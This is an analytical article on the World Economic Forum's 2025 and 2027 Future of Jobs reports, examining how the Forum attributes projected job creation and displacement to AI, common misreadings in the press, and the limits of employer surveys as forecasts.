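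The Forum also studied where people in shrinking jobs could go, and found that employers expect 44% of the closest alternatives to shrink as well. Gibson reports that cashiers, who face the largest losses, have no similar role in the survey that employers expect to grow. Many displaced workers could therefore have no realistic next job, even with a net gain of 89 million jobs.

### AI's share in three editions

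In the Forum's 2023 report, about half of companies expected AI to create jobs and about a quarter expected it to displace them. The report did not estimate how many of the projected 69 million jobs created or 83 million lost would be due to AI, and those numbers can't be worked out from the shares of companies.

The Forum began to publish numbers of jobs for each trend in the 2025 report:

| | 2025 report | 2027 report |
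|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025–2030 | 2027–2032 |
| Jobs created, all trends | 170 million | 217 million |
| Jobs created by AI | 11 million (6%) | 19 million (9%) |
| Jobs displaced, all trends | 92 million | 128 million |
| Jobs displaced by AI | 9 million (10%) | 18 million (14%) |
| Net effect of AI | +1.8 million | +0.4 million |

The last column shows a net gain of 0.4 million jobs, which is smaller than the difference between 19 and 18 million because the Forum rounded both numbers. Before rounding, the estimates must have been between 18.5 and 19 million jobs created by AI and between 18 and 18.5 million displaced.

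Displacement attributed to AI has doubled in less than two years. A larger workforce explains only part of the increase, because AI displacement also rose as a share of covered jobs, from about 0.8% to about 1.2%. AI accounts for a quarter of the increase in total displacement between the two editions, but the Forum attributes about 86% of the displacement in the 2027 report to other causes.

The AI category may have changed between the two reports. In 2025 the World Economic Forum called it "AI and information processing technologies" and gave big data and virtual reality as examples. Ndubuisi Francis (2026), writing in the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY, describes the 2027 category as generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. In its key findings, the Forum just calls the category AI. If the new category is narrower, the real increase in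 expected displacement is larger than the table suggests.

The questions seem to have changed too. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 report, 86% of employers expected AI and information processing to transform their business. In the 2027 report, 60% expect AI to affect their organisation's growth. The Forum probably asked about a narrower technology or a different kind of effect, or limited how many trends each company could choose. Employers are unlikely to have become less interested in AI while doubling the number of jobs they expected it to displace.

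The figures for robots also changed sharply. In 2025 the Forum expected robots and autonomous systems to cause the largest net loss of any trend, at 4.8 million jobs. Kitson (2026) reports in *Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032* that automation and robotics add almost 2 million jobs in the 2027 report. Employers may have changed their minds about robots, or they may now attribute some of those losses to AI.

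The same could have happened with digital access. In the 2025 report, the Forum attributed 19 million new jobs and 9 million displaced jobs to "broadening digital access", more than to any other trend. A bank that replaces branch staff with an app containing a chatbot could reasonably name either digital access or AI as the cause. If more banks now name AI, AI's share of the totals will grow even though the banks are closing the same branches.

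### How the Forum assigns jobs to AI

For the 2025 report, employers named the trends and technologies behind the job growth and decline they expected. The Forum combined these answers with ILO head counts to estimate how many jobs each trend would create and displace.

AI's share is hard to isolate because employers often see several causes for one change. For example, they attributed the decline of graphic designers to both AI and digital access. The World Economic Forum explains in its 2025 appendix how it scaled up the growth of each occupation, but gives no rule for dividing that growth among trends.

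Suppose employers expect 90,000 cashier jobs to disappear, and name AI, robots and digital access as the causes. One method would divide the loss equally and attribute 30,000 jobs to AI. Another would count the whole loss under every cause, attributing 90,000 jobs to AI and 270,000 to the three causes combined. A third would assign the whole loss to the cause employers named most often, so AI's figure would be either 90,000 or zero.

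Comparing the totals does not show which rule the Forum used. The net effects of the 21 trends in the 2025 report add up to about 42 million jobs, while the projected net gain is 78 million. Some employers may have named no trend for some of their growing jobs, which could explain the gap. The published trend figures do not account for the whole net gain, and AI's share of the totals is only approximate.

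The 2027 figures probably have a similar gap. The Forum attributes the 217 million and 128 million jobs to five macrotrends: technology, geopolitics, the economy, demographic change, and climate and energy. According to CFi.CN, technology adds 23 million net jobs. Kitson credits the same number to digital infrastructure and cybersecurity alone. That cannot be a net figure, because the Forum's largest net effect for any single trend is 11.2 million, for growing working-age populations, so two trends could add at most 22.4 million. Climate and energy add another 10.1 million.

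Technology, growing populations, and climate and energy together account for about 44 million of the 89 million net jobs. If ageing is the only other demographic trend, as it was in 2025, it can add at most 11.2 million. Geopolitical and economic trends would then have to account for more than 33 million, yet the World Economic Forum expects several of these trends to have a "more limited direct impact on job creation".

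The number of employers who name a trend also has little to do with the number of jobs the Forum attributes to it. Only 24% of employers named growing working-age populations as a key trend, but that trend has the largest net effect on jobs. AI, which 60% named, has almost no net effect. A trend linked to very common jobs, such as teaching, can account for millions of jobs even if few employers name it.

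The estimate of AI's net effect is especially fragile. It is a gain of 0.4 million jobs, the difference between jobs created and jobs displaced, which are each more than 18 million. If employers had attributed just 3% more displacement to AI, the Forum would have reported a net loss, so even the sign of the estimate should not be taken as a finding.

The Forum also measures change from current employment, not from what employment would have been without AI, and no rule for dividing jobs could solve that problem. If a company has 100 accountants and plans to have 110 in five years, but would have needed 130 without AI, then AI has reduced the number of jobs by 20. The company still reports accountants as a growing occupation, and the Forum counts ten jobs created. If the company would have needed 110 without AI but now plans to stay at 100, it reports a stable occupation and the Forum counts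 no change.

The Forum's figures can also miss jobs that AI saves. A company may keep a factory open only because AI has made it profitable, and report its workforce as stable. The figures describe the jobs employers expect to add or cut and the reasons they give. They do not measure how many more or fewer jobs there would be without AI, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether AI will destroy jobs.

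### Two misreadings

Some news reports attribute all of the projected job creation and displacement to AI. *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026), in the Indian newspaper The Avenue Mail, makes this mistake in both its headline and its first sentence. Its figures are about eleven times the Forum's estimate of jobs created by AI and seven times its estimate of jobs displaced by AI. It also attributes the net gain of 89 million jobs to AI, although the Forum attributes only 0.4 million of that gain to AI.

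A milder version appears in an article on the Forum's own website about how AI is changing work. *AI is speeding workforce turnover* (Ni, 2026) cites the 2025 report's figures of 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced to show the "scale and urgency of this transition". Ni, who runs the recruitment company Adecco's business in China, does not write that AI causes all of these changes, but a reader could easily conclude that it does.

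Other outlets reported AI's part correctly but described it differently. Euronews' *World Economic Forum projects 89 million more jobs by 2032* (2026) puts the net effect "close to zero", while Gibson calls it "moderately positive". Euronews' description is more accurate, since the net 0.4 million jobs are about 0.03% of a workforce of 1.5 billion. But a net effect near zero can involve a great deal of disruption, because AI would create or displace about 37 million jobs.

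In its 2025 report, the Forum also found that 40% of employers planned to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. This is compatible with its estimate that AI would add 1.8 million net jobs, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts jobs. If four out of ten companies cut 50 jobs each and the other six add 40 each, the group gains 40 jobs even though 40% of its companies are cutting. A single company can also cut clerks while hiring engineers.

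This resolves the contradiction but doesn't show that the net gain is right. If the four companies cut 100 jobs each instead, the group loses 160 jobs, and 40% of companies are still cutting. The percentage indicates how common such plans are, but not how many jobs they would cut.

In the 2027 report, employers expect to use AI in 79% of roles and to raise productivity with it in more than half. The 79% figure could cause a similar confusion, because using AI in a role is very different from eliminating the role. According to Gibson, nearly six in ten employers plan to redesign jobs so that people do different tasks, and half plan to help workers move from declining to growing jobs.

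### Other surveys of executives

A survey with better sampling points to a small net loss of jobs. *Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It used stratified samples, dividing firms into groups, for instance by size and industry, and recruiting from each, so that one kind of company is less likely to dominate the results.

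More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. The researchers also surveyed employees, who expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

A decline of 0.7% among 1.5 billion workers would be a loss of about 10 million jobs, compared with a gain of 0.4 million. This is only an illustration, since four rich countries don't represent the rest of the world well. The wording of the survey questions may explain part of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's effect on total employment at the firm, so an executive could include people the firm would otherwise have hired. Those jobs are easy to miss in the Forum's survey, as the example of the accountants shows.

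In both surveys, the expected net effect is small, but executives expect much more change in the next few years than they have seen so far. That expectation makes the evidence from the past less reassuring than it looks. If most firms have seen little effect of AI on their employment, they have little basis for forecasting the next three or five years.

The Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, published in January 2026, considers far less stable futures. It describes four scenarios for 2030, based on how quickly AI advances and how well prepared workers are. If AI advances quickly and workers are prepared, productivity surges and new occupations appear. If workers are unprepared, companies automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment rises. In the other two scenarios, AI advances more slowly, and people either work productively alongside it or fall behind.

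These scenarios are not forecasts, and the Forum did not assign them probabilities. They are still a useful comparison because the 2027 report gives a single estimate without a range. The scenario report also cited a survey of more than 10,000 executives, in which 54% expected AI to displace existing jobs and only 24% expected it to create new ones. Employers surveyed for the 2023 report gave almost the opposite answer. The surveys are separate, so the difference may not reflect a change of mind, but it suggests that executives' optimism about AI and jobs depends a lot on who is asked and how.

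### Whether employers can foresee AI's effect

One reason to ask employers is that they make many of the decisions that affect jobs. A bank knows which branches it plans to close, which software it has ordered and how many of its clerks will soon retire. An outside economist can estimate how much of a clerk's work AI could do, but not whether the bank will use it for that work. Employers also know about obstacles that tests of the technology don't reveal, such as old computer systems, union agreements and customers who insist on talking to a person.

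This knowledge is most useful for the next year or two, and for technology companies have already tried. The projections run to 2032, and executives have no special insight into systems that AI developers have not yet released. An employer answering in 2026 has to guess what AI will be able to do by 2032, what it will cost, and how competitors will use it.

Employers' past forecasts give some reason for doubt, though the errors were not all in the same direction. In 2020 employers overestimated how quickly companies would adopt technology they already knew about. Those who predicted in 2023 that jobs for graphic designers would grow apparently did not foresee how useful image generators would become.

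AI's expected displacement doubled between the last two editions, which might be another such correction. The 18 million figure is not reliable whether or not the Forum changed the category or the questions. If they stayed roughly the same, employers changed their five-year outlook substantially in about two years and could do so again before 2032. If the Forum changed either one, the two editions' figures are not comparable.

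Employers also cannot report the plans of companies that do not exist yet. A new firm might use AI to offer legal advice at a tenth of the usual price, hiring a few hundred people and putting thousands of paralegals at established firms out of work. Neither the new jobs nor the lost ones would appear in a survey of today's large employers. New firms could also create occupations that are not yet on the list.

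Adding up companies' plans can give the wrong total even if every plan is reported accurately. Suppose three insurers each plan to use AI to win customers from the other two, and each expects to hire 1,000 people as a result. The plans add up to 3,000 new jobs, but they cannot all succeed, and the likely outcome is that one insurer grows and the others shrink. Companies rarely plan to lose to their competitors, so a survey of plans probably overstates job creation and understates displacement.

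Employers' answers are reasonable evidence that companies intend to employ fewer cashiers and data entry clerks, especially since the same occupations have come up in edition after edition. But the answers are weak evidence about AI's net effect on employment in 2032, which depends on competition between firms and on technology that none of the respondents has seen.
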